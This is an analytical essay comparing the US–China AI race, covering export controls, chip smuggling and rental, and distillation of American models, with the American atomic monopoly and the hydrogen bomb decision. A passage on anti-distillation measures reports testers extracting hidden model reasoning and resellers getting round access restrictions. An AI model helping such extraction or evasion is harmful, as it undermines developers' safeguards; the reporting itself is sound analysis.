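The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times since. The aim is to preserve the American lead by limiting Chinese compute. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critique in The Cairo Review, describes the controls as the defensive half of a strategy whose other half was helping American companies reach AGI. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer. Anthropic thinks the right policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

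Export controls have had their clearest effect on chip production in China. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it can't sell them to Chinese customers. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Some observers worry that the controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips years before the controls began, so they can't have caused all of that effort.

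Export controls have been much less effective at keeping American chips out of Chinese hands. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some legally and smuggle others. They rent most of the rest in foreign data centres, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore, because the rules covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers there.

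The largest failure involved TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. According to Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, TSMC unknowingly made about three million chip dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through another company. The dies gave China as much computing power as about a million of Nvidia's best chips from 2023.

Heim, who studied compute at the research institute RAND, predicted in 2025 that China would probably match American models that year. China was still about seven and a half months behind on Epoch's index in December. But his explanation of why export controls couldn't rule out a match still holds. A country that is short of chips can gather enough of them to train one excellent model. The shortage hurts more when the country wants to train many models or serve millions of users. Export controls should therefore protect a lead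 in the amount of AI deployed better than a lead in the best single model.

Stricter enforcement seems to help. When the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. But that figure overstates the loss of compute, because Chinese companies can still rent chips that stay in Malaysia. The US government has since moved against renting too. Tom's Hardware relays reports from November 2026 that data centres in the region now have spare capacity and that Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has postponed releases because it cannot get enough chips.

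American policy causes only part of the Chinese shortage. In testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan attributed it to export controls and to limited capital, especially at the startups. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Beijing has also contributed. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect China's own chip industry.

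### Measures against distillation

American AI companies have tried to make their models harder to copy. They now hide most of a model's reasoning and show users only the answer or a summary. They also use automated systems to detect customers who seem to be collecting training data. Anthropic has begun to charge for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses to answer them. It expects its measures against copying to cost 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue.

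The US government has supported them so far mainly with warnings. In April 2026 the White House's science office accused foreign entities, mostly Chinese, in a memorandum of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments.

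Early results from defences against distillation look impressive, but both companies are evaluating their own defences. Anthropic says that its measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it can count only the distillation that it detects. OpenAI hired testers to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and their success rate fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards.

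ChinaTalk gives reasons to think that Chinese companies will still be able to train on the output of American models. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning offers little protection in programming, because the customer still sees the code and the steps the model took. A follower can run the code to check that it works and then train on it. Programming was also the main target of the campaigns Anthropic reported. CNAS notes that once one Chinese company has learned from an American model, others can learn from the Chinese one, which is often free to download.

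A fall in the amount of data collected is also weak evidence about capability. Epoch AI calculates that about four billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process, are enough to distil R1, while a single Chinese company may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A company with that much could lose 90 per cent of it and still have more than enough for a model like R1, though newer models probably require more. Better evidence will come from Chinese models trained entirely after the new measures began.

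### Whether racing ahead speeds up the followers

Arbel and Tokson argue that, contrary to the usual idea of a race, a leader in AI who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too, because knowledge about AI leaks so readily. Their main example is o1. Before its release, much of the American lead depended on chips, data and money. Afterwards, the contest shifted towards algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate as well as follow.

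Since then, Chinese models have stayed closer than they were in May 2024, when their lag on Epoch's index was longest. But Chinese companies also invested far more in language models after ChatGPT, so they might have caught up somewhat even without o1.

A follower can also speed up without catching up. Suppose every American advance takes six months to reach China. If American companies start to advance twice as fast, Chinese models will soon improve twice as fast too, but they will still be six months behind. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who goes faster when the boat does but never passes it. On this view, racing doesn't lengthen the lead time, and both countries reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

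Anthropic argues the opposite, that compute can make the lead last. More compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, which then get more out of the same compute. AI that speeds up AI research would strengthen this effect. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would benefit from the stricter rules it recommends. Its argument is also hard to disprove because it attributes the closeness of Chinese models largely to smuggling, renting and distillation, so a short lead is as consistent with it as a long one.

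Writers with less at stake reach a similar but milder conclusion. Epoch AI considers compute the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It is much less sure about the longer term, when China may make better chips. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China steals American algorithms and finished models but remains three to six months behind through 2028 because it lacks compute.

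The two sides agree on more than it seems. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that ASML's most advanced machines use to print chips. Both technologies depend on factories, large investments and practical knowledge that is hard to write down. The best AI chips are made with extreme ultraviolet lithography, so the American lead in AI rests partly on one of these lasting leads. Chinese companies have probably not caught up because they have less compute, though leaking knowledge has probably kept them from falling further behind.

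Cutting off the leaks might also change what the followers do. AI Under Heaven compares Chinese AI with the Soviet chip industry, whose engineers were ordered to copy American chips exactly and so always stayed behind. According to the Chinese technology outlet LatePost, Zhang gave a similar reason for ByteDance's decision, telling his staff that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and that a company relying on it would struggle to get ahead. If American companies stop distillation, their lead should grow at first, but more of their Chinese competitors would then have to learn to develop models without it.

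## The atomic bomb and the American monopoly, 1939 to 1949

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. The German chemist Otto Hahn had discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, a process called fission. In April 1939 French physicists published evidence that fission could set off a chain reaction, and about a week later the German war office started a secret project. Several of the scientists who urged Britain and the United States to respond, among them Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, were émigrés of Jewish descent.

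The American response was slow at first. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) describes how President Roosevelt took an early interest, but the work stayed with a badly run, poorly funded committee. British scientists worked out how to make a uranium bomb and sent their findings to Washington in 1941, where the head of the committee filed the report without showing it to his own scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. After that, the United States committed far more than any other country. Its spending rose from about $15 million in the first three years to $1.8 billion in the next three.

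In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American bombs were due. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, by the historian Alex Wellerstein, points out that Compton had no intelligence about the German project. He assumed, correctly, that German scientists were as capable and as well informed as his own. But the warning also helped him argue for speeding up the American project, which he wanted.

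At almost the same time, the Germans made the opposite choice. They judged that a bomb would take an immense effort that they could hardly spare during the war, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They carried on with a modest programme of reactor research, and from 1942 onwards only the Allies were racing to build a bomb.

### Finding out that Germany was behind

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, took charge of American intelligence on foreign atomic work in the summer of 1943. By the end of that year British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. The British had a spy inside a German scientific publisher, they found it suspiciously easy to follow the movements of the leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and they saw no sign of the industrial effort that a bomb would need. Groves agreed in January 1944 that a German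 atomic attack was unlikely, but he would not treat this conclusion as final while reports persisted that Germany had enough uranium.

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few congressmen in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of the same men that it had been in such a race "in the early part of this effort".

Firmer evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers that followed the Allied armies across Europe to seize documents, laboratories and physicists. After the fall of Strasbourg in November 1944, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him later calling the evidence "irrefutable". He was less sure at the time, and Groves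 seems to have had some doubt until the Allies captured the remaining German scientists and materials in the spring of 1945.

Groves's caution was reasonable up to a point. Nobody can prove that a secret project does not exist, and a German bomb would have been a catastrophe even late in the war. But the same argument could justify continuing the American project no matter how weak the evidence of a rival became.

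### Why the project went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, joined the project to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. He resigned when it became clear in late 1944 that Hitler would not have one, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He was the only scientist to leave for that reason.

In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat gives several reasons why his colleagues stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought the majority were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

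The project's leaders had also come to see other purposes for the bomb. In 1943, Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, discussed with Roosevelt how the emphasis would shift if Japan became the target. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat published this four decades later and did not vouch for the exact words, but Groves said something similar at a government hearing in 1954, when he testified that he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge.

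A race to build a weapon can continue after the rival that prompted it is no longer a threat. In late 1944, evidence found in Strasbourg indicated that Germany was not close to having an atomic bomb, which removed the Manhattan Project's original reason for hurrying. But by then the project had factories, a workforce and a timetable, and the United States was also at war with Japan.

### The risk of igniting the atmosphere

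In the summer of 1942, a group under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was studying whether a fission explosion could set off a larger one in hydrogen. Edward Teller, a member of the group, noticed that the explosion would be hotter than anything before it on Earth. The heat might cause nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the sea to fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the planet. Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton, who recalled thinking that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk.

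To settle the question, physicists compared how fast burning air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. Call the rate of gain from fusion P and the rate of loss, mostly through radiation from electrons, L. The fire can spread only where P is greater than L, so the ratio

safety factor = L / P

has to stay above 1 at every temperature that a bomb could produce.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a secret report in 1946. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption, such as that nitrogen nuclei react far more readily than anyone expected. According to Yiu (2020), in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, energy losses were still about a thousand times the gains at 11 billion kelvin, whereas a real bomb briefly reaches tens of millions. This safety factor fell to about 1.6 at slightly over 100 billion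 kelvin, but only bombs vastly larger than any then under consideration could have heated the air that much.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, made a simpler argument in a 1946 article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished as Bethe (2020). He noted that the material around an atomic bomb stays much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, where fusion already proceeds slowly. Fusion should therefore be even rarer around a bomb.

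Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes Bethe as saying that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", and he soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's first estimate. Teller and the others accepted in 1942 that the danger was not real. Some of the scientists were still joking about it a few minutes before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. When James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw the flash, he thought for an instant that it had actually happened.

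### What margin the scientists accepted

The best-known figure for the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere is three in a million. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation in which Compton said that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been higher than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe later denied that anyone had found such a probability and wrote that ignition was "simply impossible".

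Bethe is probably right about the calculation. Comparing gains and losses gives a safety factor, which nobody can convert into odds without estimating how likely the calculation is to be wrong. Compton's figure is more useful as evidence of the risk he would have tolerated.

The larger problem was the chance of a mistake. Ord compares the ignition calculation with one that Los Alamos made for Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The scientists predicted five megatons and got three times as much, because they had assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. They made this error although they had spent longer on that calculation and knew more about fusion by then. Ord argues that, with the whole world at stake, the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1 per cent, and he doubts that the team could claim this. The Nuclear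 Secrecy Blog notes that even the 1946 report ended by calling for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Later work confirmed the answer. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that the oceans would burn only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons. Ord criticizes how the wartime scientists reached their conclusion. Secrecy ruled out external review, and people who badly wanted the bomb were checking whether it was safe to build one. He suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem independently, or a "red team" could have looked for the best arguments against going ahead.

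Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, cite the Manhattan Project as a case in which uncertainty about a rival favoured development over safety. The project's handling of the risk that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere only partly supports this. The scientists took the danger seriously and did the first calculations three years before the Trinity test. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the war with Japan set the timetable, and an independent check in the weeks before Trinity could no longer have let Germany get the bomb first. The United States had a large lead over every other country but used none of it to get an independent check on the largest risk its scientists had identified.

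### A monopoly with few bombs

For the next four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. According to figures the American government later declassified, it had very few until 1948.

| Year | Atomic bombs in the American stockpile |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Some historians' counts are higher, but they show the same slow start. Wartime planners had expected faster production. In the summer of 1945, Groves thought he would have three or four bombs ready in September alone. After Japan surrendered, production slowed because many scientists and technicians went home and the plutonium-producing reactors developed faults.

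The bombs were also hard to use. Until 1948 the stockpile consisted mainly of plutonium bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. Each weighed nearly five tonnes, and a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about 30 B-29 bombers could carry them, all from one unit in New Mexico. The B-29 could not fly from the United States to Moscow and back, so an attack would have depended on bases in Britain or elsewhere overseas.

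The United States had a long lead in a working device but a much shorter one in deployed quantity. It did not have 50 bombs until three years after Hiroshima, about a year before its monopoly ended.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

American officials disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. Bush and Conant told Stimson in September 1944 that a country with good scientific and technical resources could reach the American position in three or four years. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as many as 20.

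| Who made the forecast | When | When they expected a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Three or four years to reach the American position of 1944 |
| Groves | From 1945 | After 15 to 20 years |
| CIA | July 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| Actual test | | 29 August 1949 |

Groves's forecast depended heavily on his belief that the Soviet Union had little high-grade uranium ore of its own. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's supply of such ore. But uranium is common in low-grade ore, which a determined government can mine at greater cost. Soviet troops had also captured uranium in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, said this uranium let him start his first plutonium reactor about a year earlier.

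The CIA's forecast was nearer but still almost four years too late. The agency repeated it on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, finds that intelligence agencies, the armed forces, scientists and political leaders all shared the error. He blames it on the United States having dismantled much of its intelligence apparatus after the war. Analysts had little information from inside the Soviet Union, so they extrapolated from the American and German projects. Because their estimates put the Soviet bomb years away, nobody felt any urgency about rebuilding the intelligence effort, so the estimates did not improve.

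When Americans had little information about a rival, they relied on their opinion of its scientists and industry, and so assumed that Germany was ahead and the Soviet Union far behind. Houghton shows that better information was obtainable, because much the same organisation had correctly judged the German project in 1944. However, it had been able to send people into Strasbourg, whereas the Soviet Union was a closed country at peace.

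### What spies and the Smyth Report contributed

In September 1941 John Cairncross, a Soviet spy who was private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the British report, a copy of which had been lying in a file in Washington. Moscow therefore learned the report's contents at about the same time as the American scientists, or perhaps slightly earlier. By one Soviet estimate, spies eventually supplied 10,000 typewritten pages.

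Two contributions stand out. In March 1943 the Soviet scientists learned that a reactor running on natural uranium would produce plutonium, which could fuel a bomb without the enormous cost of separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave them a detailed description of the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates.

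Ord reports that historians often credit espionage with saving the Soviet Union one to two years. The higher figure comes from Richard Rhodes, who reasons that without spies Soviet scientists would have learned about plutonium in August 1945 instead of March 1943. On these estimates, a Soviet programme without spies would have tested its first bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. That is still about two to three years before the date the CIA considered most probable, so espionage explains at most slightly more than half of the agency's error.

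The United States published a good deal itself. Groves expected his scientists to talk once they went back to their universities, so he commissioned a public account to set out which facts they could discuss. This account, the Smyth Report, came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It described how to separate uranium, build reactors and make plutonium, but left out implosion.

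The report would have helped other countries greatly, but Soviet scientists already knew most of it and used it chiefly to check whether their spies' information was reliable. They did learn something from a sentence that the editors removed from the second edition. It was about reactor poisoning, in which the by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line, noticed the omission and realised that the problem was important.

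The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most valuable secret, that an atomic bomb could be built. Until then, a government that funded a bomb programme risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after the bombing, much as AI companies invested in reasoning models once they saw from o1 that the approach worked.

### The Baruch Plan

Some people wanted to share control of the technology before the monopoly had begun. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr feared an arms race between East and West, and during the war he proposed bringing in the Soviet Union as a partner. Roosevelt was interested enough to send him to Churchill, who dismissed the idea because he distrusted the Soviets.

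After the war, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, recommended that an international authority control all material that could be used to make bombs. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators and demanded that no country be able to veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was in place.

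The Soviet Union replied five days later with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones before settling inspection, the reverse of the American order. It also refused to give up its veto. During the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The UN's atomic commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

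The American lead made agreement harder. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its own programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm with no way to check whether others were building bombs. Each side also had a reason to wait, because many Americans expected to keep the monopoly for years and Soviet leaders knew from their spies how to build a bomb.

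Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the negotiations for lessons about other powerful technologies. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), they find that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support, but that the support may be "tenuous and cynical". They also expect secrecy to play an important and perhaps harmful part, and think policymaking may look more like muddling through than grand strategy. The Baruch Plan is weak evidence either way on whether a leader can turn its lead into an agreement, because it is unclear how many of the plan's supporters meant it to succeed.

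### Eastern Europe and Berlin

In September 1945 James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, went to London to negotiate peace treaties for Eastern Europe with the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Byrnes had hoped the atomic bomb would make the Soviets more cooperative. Molotov jokingly asked him whether he had one in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. Over the next three years, while the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs, communists took full control of Poland, Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary, and in February 1948 seized power in Czechoslovakia.

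The bomb was poorly suited to this purpose. Soviet troops already occupied most of the region, and a threat to destroy Moscow over the composition of the Polish government would have been hard to believe. The United States never openly made such a threat.

The Berlin blockade is a better test because the Soviet Union was challenging an American position. In June 1948 it closed the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin. The following month President Truman sent about 60 B-29s to Britain. Newspapers took them for atomic bombers, but none had been modified to carry an atomic bomb. The United States and Britain supplied West Berlin by air for almost a year. Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes, and the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949.

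The monopoly didn't prevent the Berlin blockade, which failed because of the airlift. The monopoly may have helped limit the Soviet response to the airlift, but shooting down American aircraft would have risked war with the world's richest country even if the bomb had not existed.

### The argument for preventive war

A few Americans wanted to use the monopoly to stop rivals from ever getting the bomb. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the country were "ruthlessly realistic" it would not allow any power that was not a firm ally to have atomic weapons, and would destroy a rival's capacity to make them before it became a threat. In Britain the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control.

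In *Nuclear Monopoly*, the political scientist George Quester (2000) treats America's failure to attack the Soviet Union during its monopoly as a puzzle. The United States expected to face a hostile nuclear power for decades, and for four years it could have attacked without fear of nuclear retaliation. Moral restraint does not easily explain why it held back, since it had recently bombed German and Japanese cities.

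The United States had military reasons for restraint. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but they did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The United States might therefore have lost its allies in a preventive war, and its troops would still have had to fight a long conventional war.

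Moral objections also counted against preventive war. NSC-68, American officials' 1950 review of strategy, rejected it because it probably wouldn't make the Soviet leaders capitulate and because many Americans would find it repugnant. That year the Secretary of the Navy suggested in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war for peace. The White House disowned the speech, and Truman told the nation that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

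The historian Marc Trachtenberg (1988), in *A "Wasting Asset"*, shows that the idea of preventive war was more respectable in private than these statements suggest. The asset was the American nuclear advantage, which would lose value as the Soviet arsenal grew. Well into the 1950s, officials and officers discussed how to exploit it, and in 1953 President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to choose the best moment for war. His administration did not rule out preventive war in a formal policy paper until the end of 1954.

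The debate was therefore most intense after the monopoly had ended. The forecasts help explain this, because officials saw no deadline as long as they expected the monopoly to last until 1953 or later. The Soviet test made the question urgent, but by then an attack could no longer prevent the first Soviet bomb.

### Why the monopoly brought so little

One explanation for why the United States did not use its monopoly is that its lead was too small. With nine bombs in 1946, it could not have defeated the Soviet Union from the air, and the Harmon committee doubted that even 133 would be enough. This explanation fits the military evidence well, but the small stockpile was partly a choice. If the United States had wanted to use its monopoly, it would have tried harder to keep its scientists and repair its reactors.

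A second explanation is that American leaders chose restraint. Truman kept the bombs under civilian control, and in July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, he turned down the armed forces' request for custody of them. He told his advisers that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women and children. It is hard to say whether this restraint would have held if the bombs had promised a quick victory. Truman had allowed their use on two cities in 1945, when he expected them to help end the war.

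The third possibility is that the monopoly deterred the Soviet Union from attacking Western Europe. The Soviet army was much larger than the Western forces facing it and did not advance. But the Soviet Union had lost some 27 million people in the war, and Stalin may never have intended to invade.

Events after 1949 offer a little more support for deterrence. Stalin had refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South but changed his mind in early 1950. He told the North Korean leader that the Americans were less likely to intervene now that the Soviet Union had the bomb. But he also mentioned the communist victory in China, and American troops had left South Korea in 1949, so the loss of the monopoly was one of several influences.

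These explanations are compatible, because the first two concern what the United States could have forced other countries to do and the third concerns what it could prevent. There is strong evidence that the monopoly was of little use for changing the situation in Eastern Europe. The evidence that it protected Western Europe is much weaker, though nobody can rule out that it did.

### If the technology had spread or grown faster

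Much of this history depended on how slowly anyone could make bombs. Ord calculates that each uranium bomb cost the United States about $97 million to produce, excluding the cost of building the factories. The leader therefore had the technology for years before it had enough weapons to matter. A leader in AI might be able to use its advantage within weeks, because once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow.

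Faster copying would also shorten a lead in AI. Ord estimates that the main ideas of the British and American programmes leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough, despite wartime secrecy. The Soviet Union then needed years to build reactors and produce plutonium. Stealing a finished AI model would largely avoid a delay of that kind.

The leader in AI might also take longer to notice that it had lost its monopoly. On 3 September 1949, five days after the Soviet test, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific, from which American scientists learned that their forecasts had been wrong. Training an AI model leaves no such trace in the air, so a government that underestimated its rival might keep doing so until the rival chose to reveal what it had.

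## Could the leader have waited? The hydrogen bomb and multiple warheads

American scientists had thought about a hydrogen bomb since 1942, but the work had a low priority until the Soviet atomic test of August 1949. Over the next five months, officials and scientists argued in secret about whether to build a hydrogen bomb. Twenty years later, the United States faced a similar choice over missiles that could drop warheads on several targets. It was ahead in both cases and chose to proceed.

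### Three ways to use fusion

A boosted bomb is a fission bomb with a little fusion fuel inside. The fission explosion ignites the fuel, which releases fast neutrons, and these split more of the uranium or plutonium before the bomb blows itself apart. Most of the energy still comes from fission.

The layered bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1953 used more fusion fuel. Andrei Sakharov, a young Soviet physicist, thought of it in the autumn of 1948, and his colleagues called it the *sloika*, after a layered pastry. Ordinary uranium separates the layers of fuel. The fission core heats the uranium, which squeezes the fuel, and neutrons from the fuel then split the uranium. But the core can heat and squeeze only so much material, which limits the size of the explosion.

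In a two-stage bomb, radiation from the fission bomb fills a heavy outer case and crushes the separate container of fusion fuel before the blast reaches it. The crushed fuel burns very quickly, and designers can add more fuel to make the explosion bigger.

When American officials argued about the hydrogen bomb in 1949, nobody yet knew how to build one. The main design at the time was the "classical Super", a fission bomb at one end of a long tube of liquid deuterium. In 1950, calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the deuterium would not burn. Ulam and Edward Teller worked out the two-stage design in early 1951.

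### The advice of October 1949

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October, and all eight members present advised against the effort.

The committee opposed the hydrogen bomb but wanted more uranium and plutonium, atomic bombs suited to the battlefield, and further work on boosting. It thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, and the United States managed it in three.

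It objected on technical grounds that only a full-scale test could establish whether a design worked, and that many tests might be necessary. It also doubted the bomb's military value. A weapon that devastated hundreds of square miles would be useful mainly against cities, and it might do no more damage per dollar than fission bombs.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, signed an annex warning that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and recommending that nobody ever build one. They accepted that the Soviet Union might build one anyway, but argued that if it used the bomb, the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs about as effectively as with hydrogen bombs.

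The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex that condemned the weapon even more strongly, but they wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to develop one. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors.

According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded at his 1954 security hearing that the annex he had signed opposed the programme itself, after a lawyer read him a line from it. He had previously described the committee as opposing only a crash programme, as many accounts do.

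### The case for building it

Teller, the physicist Ernest Lawrence, Senator Brien McMahon and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, campaigned for the bomb. Its supporters argued that the Soviet Union would build one sooner or later, and that the United States would at best be choosing to become a second-class power if it held back. They also saw no moral difference between developing this weapon and developing any other.

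On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the Secretary of Defense that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. The chemist Harold Urey was "very unhappy" to conclude that the country should build the bomb, but he thought that deliberately losing the arms race would mean losing its liberties (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011).

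Most of the commissioners, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, sided with the advisers. Lilienthal feared that a crash programme would end perhaps the last good chance to base foreign policy on something better than weapons of mass destruction.

Klaus Fuchs confessed in London on 27 January 1950 to spying for the Soviet Union, according to a PBS chronology. Four days later, Truman (1950) wrote to Lilienthal directing the Commission to determine whether a hydrogen bomb was technically feasible. He left the scale and pace of the work to the Commission and the Department of Defense, and said that he would announce the decision publicly. The confession can hardly have been the main cause of his decision, since Strauss and the Joint Chiefs had been pressing for the bomb since November. According to Arms Control Wonk, Truman went ahead because he could not be sure that Stalin would match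 any American restraint.

### What the Soviet Union was already doing

Stalin's government ordered work on a hydrogen bomb before Truman made his decision. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, by the Russian weapons scientist German Goncharov, dates the first official order to 10 June 1948. That March, Fuchs had given a Soviet agent a detailed description of the American design. Although the American work was a low-priority study, Soviet leaders took the description as evidence that the United States might be making major advances, and it helped to start their own programme. The Soviet government gave one institute 48 hours to set up the theoretical group that Sakharov joined.

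Truman's public announcement then seems to have sped up that programme. *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996) reports that a Soviet committee met within four days to discuss how to advance the work. On 26 February the government ordered design and experimental work on two bombs, the layered one and a copy of the American tube. The 1948 order had mainly been to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible.

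American scientists disagreed about how much Fuchs had given away. *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) describes a secret 1952 exchange between Hans Bethe and Teller. Bethe thought that Teller's 1951 discovery had been largely accidental, and that Soviet scientists who followed the ideas of 1946 would be wasting their time. He also warned that a more intense public effort would push the Soviet Union even harder to develop the bomb. Teller replied that his discovery had only slightly modified ideas from a 1946 conference that Fuchs had attended and Bethe had not, so the Soviet Union might already be ahead.

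Waiting was safer if the design depended on a stroke of genius, because a follower might then not find it for many years. If any good team would find it, American restraint would mostly give the follower time to catch up. Soviet records partly support each man. Fuchs's 1948 papers did describe how radiation could compress fusion fuel, as Teller feared, but Yakov Zeldovich, the leading physicist with access to them, failed to see the idea's importance. Sakharov reached the two-stage idea independently, about three years after Teller.

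### The tests of 1952 to 1955

One megaton is the energy released by a million tons of TNT.

| Test | Date | Design | Energy released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike (United States) | 1 November 1952 | Two-stage, liquid fuel | 10 megatons |
| King (United States) | 16 November 1952 | Fission only | 0.5 megatons |
| Joe 4 (Soviet Union) | 12 August 1953 | Layered | 0.4 megatons |
| Castle Bravo (United States) | 1 March 1954 | Two-stage, solid fuel | 15 megatons |
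| RDS-37 (Soviet Union) | 22 November 1955 | Two-stage, solid fuel | 1.6 megatons |

King was a backup that Bethe had originally proposed as a substitute for the hydrogen bomb. It gave the United States a fission bomb slightly more powerful than the Soviet layered one.

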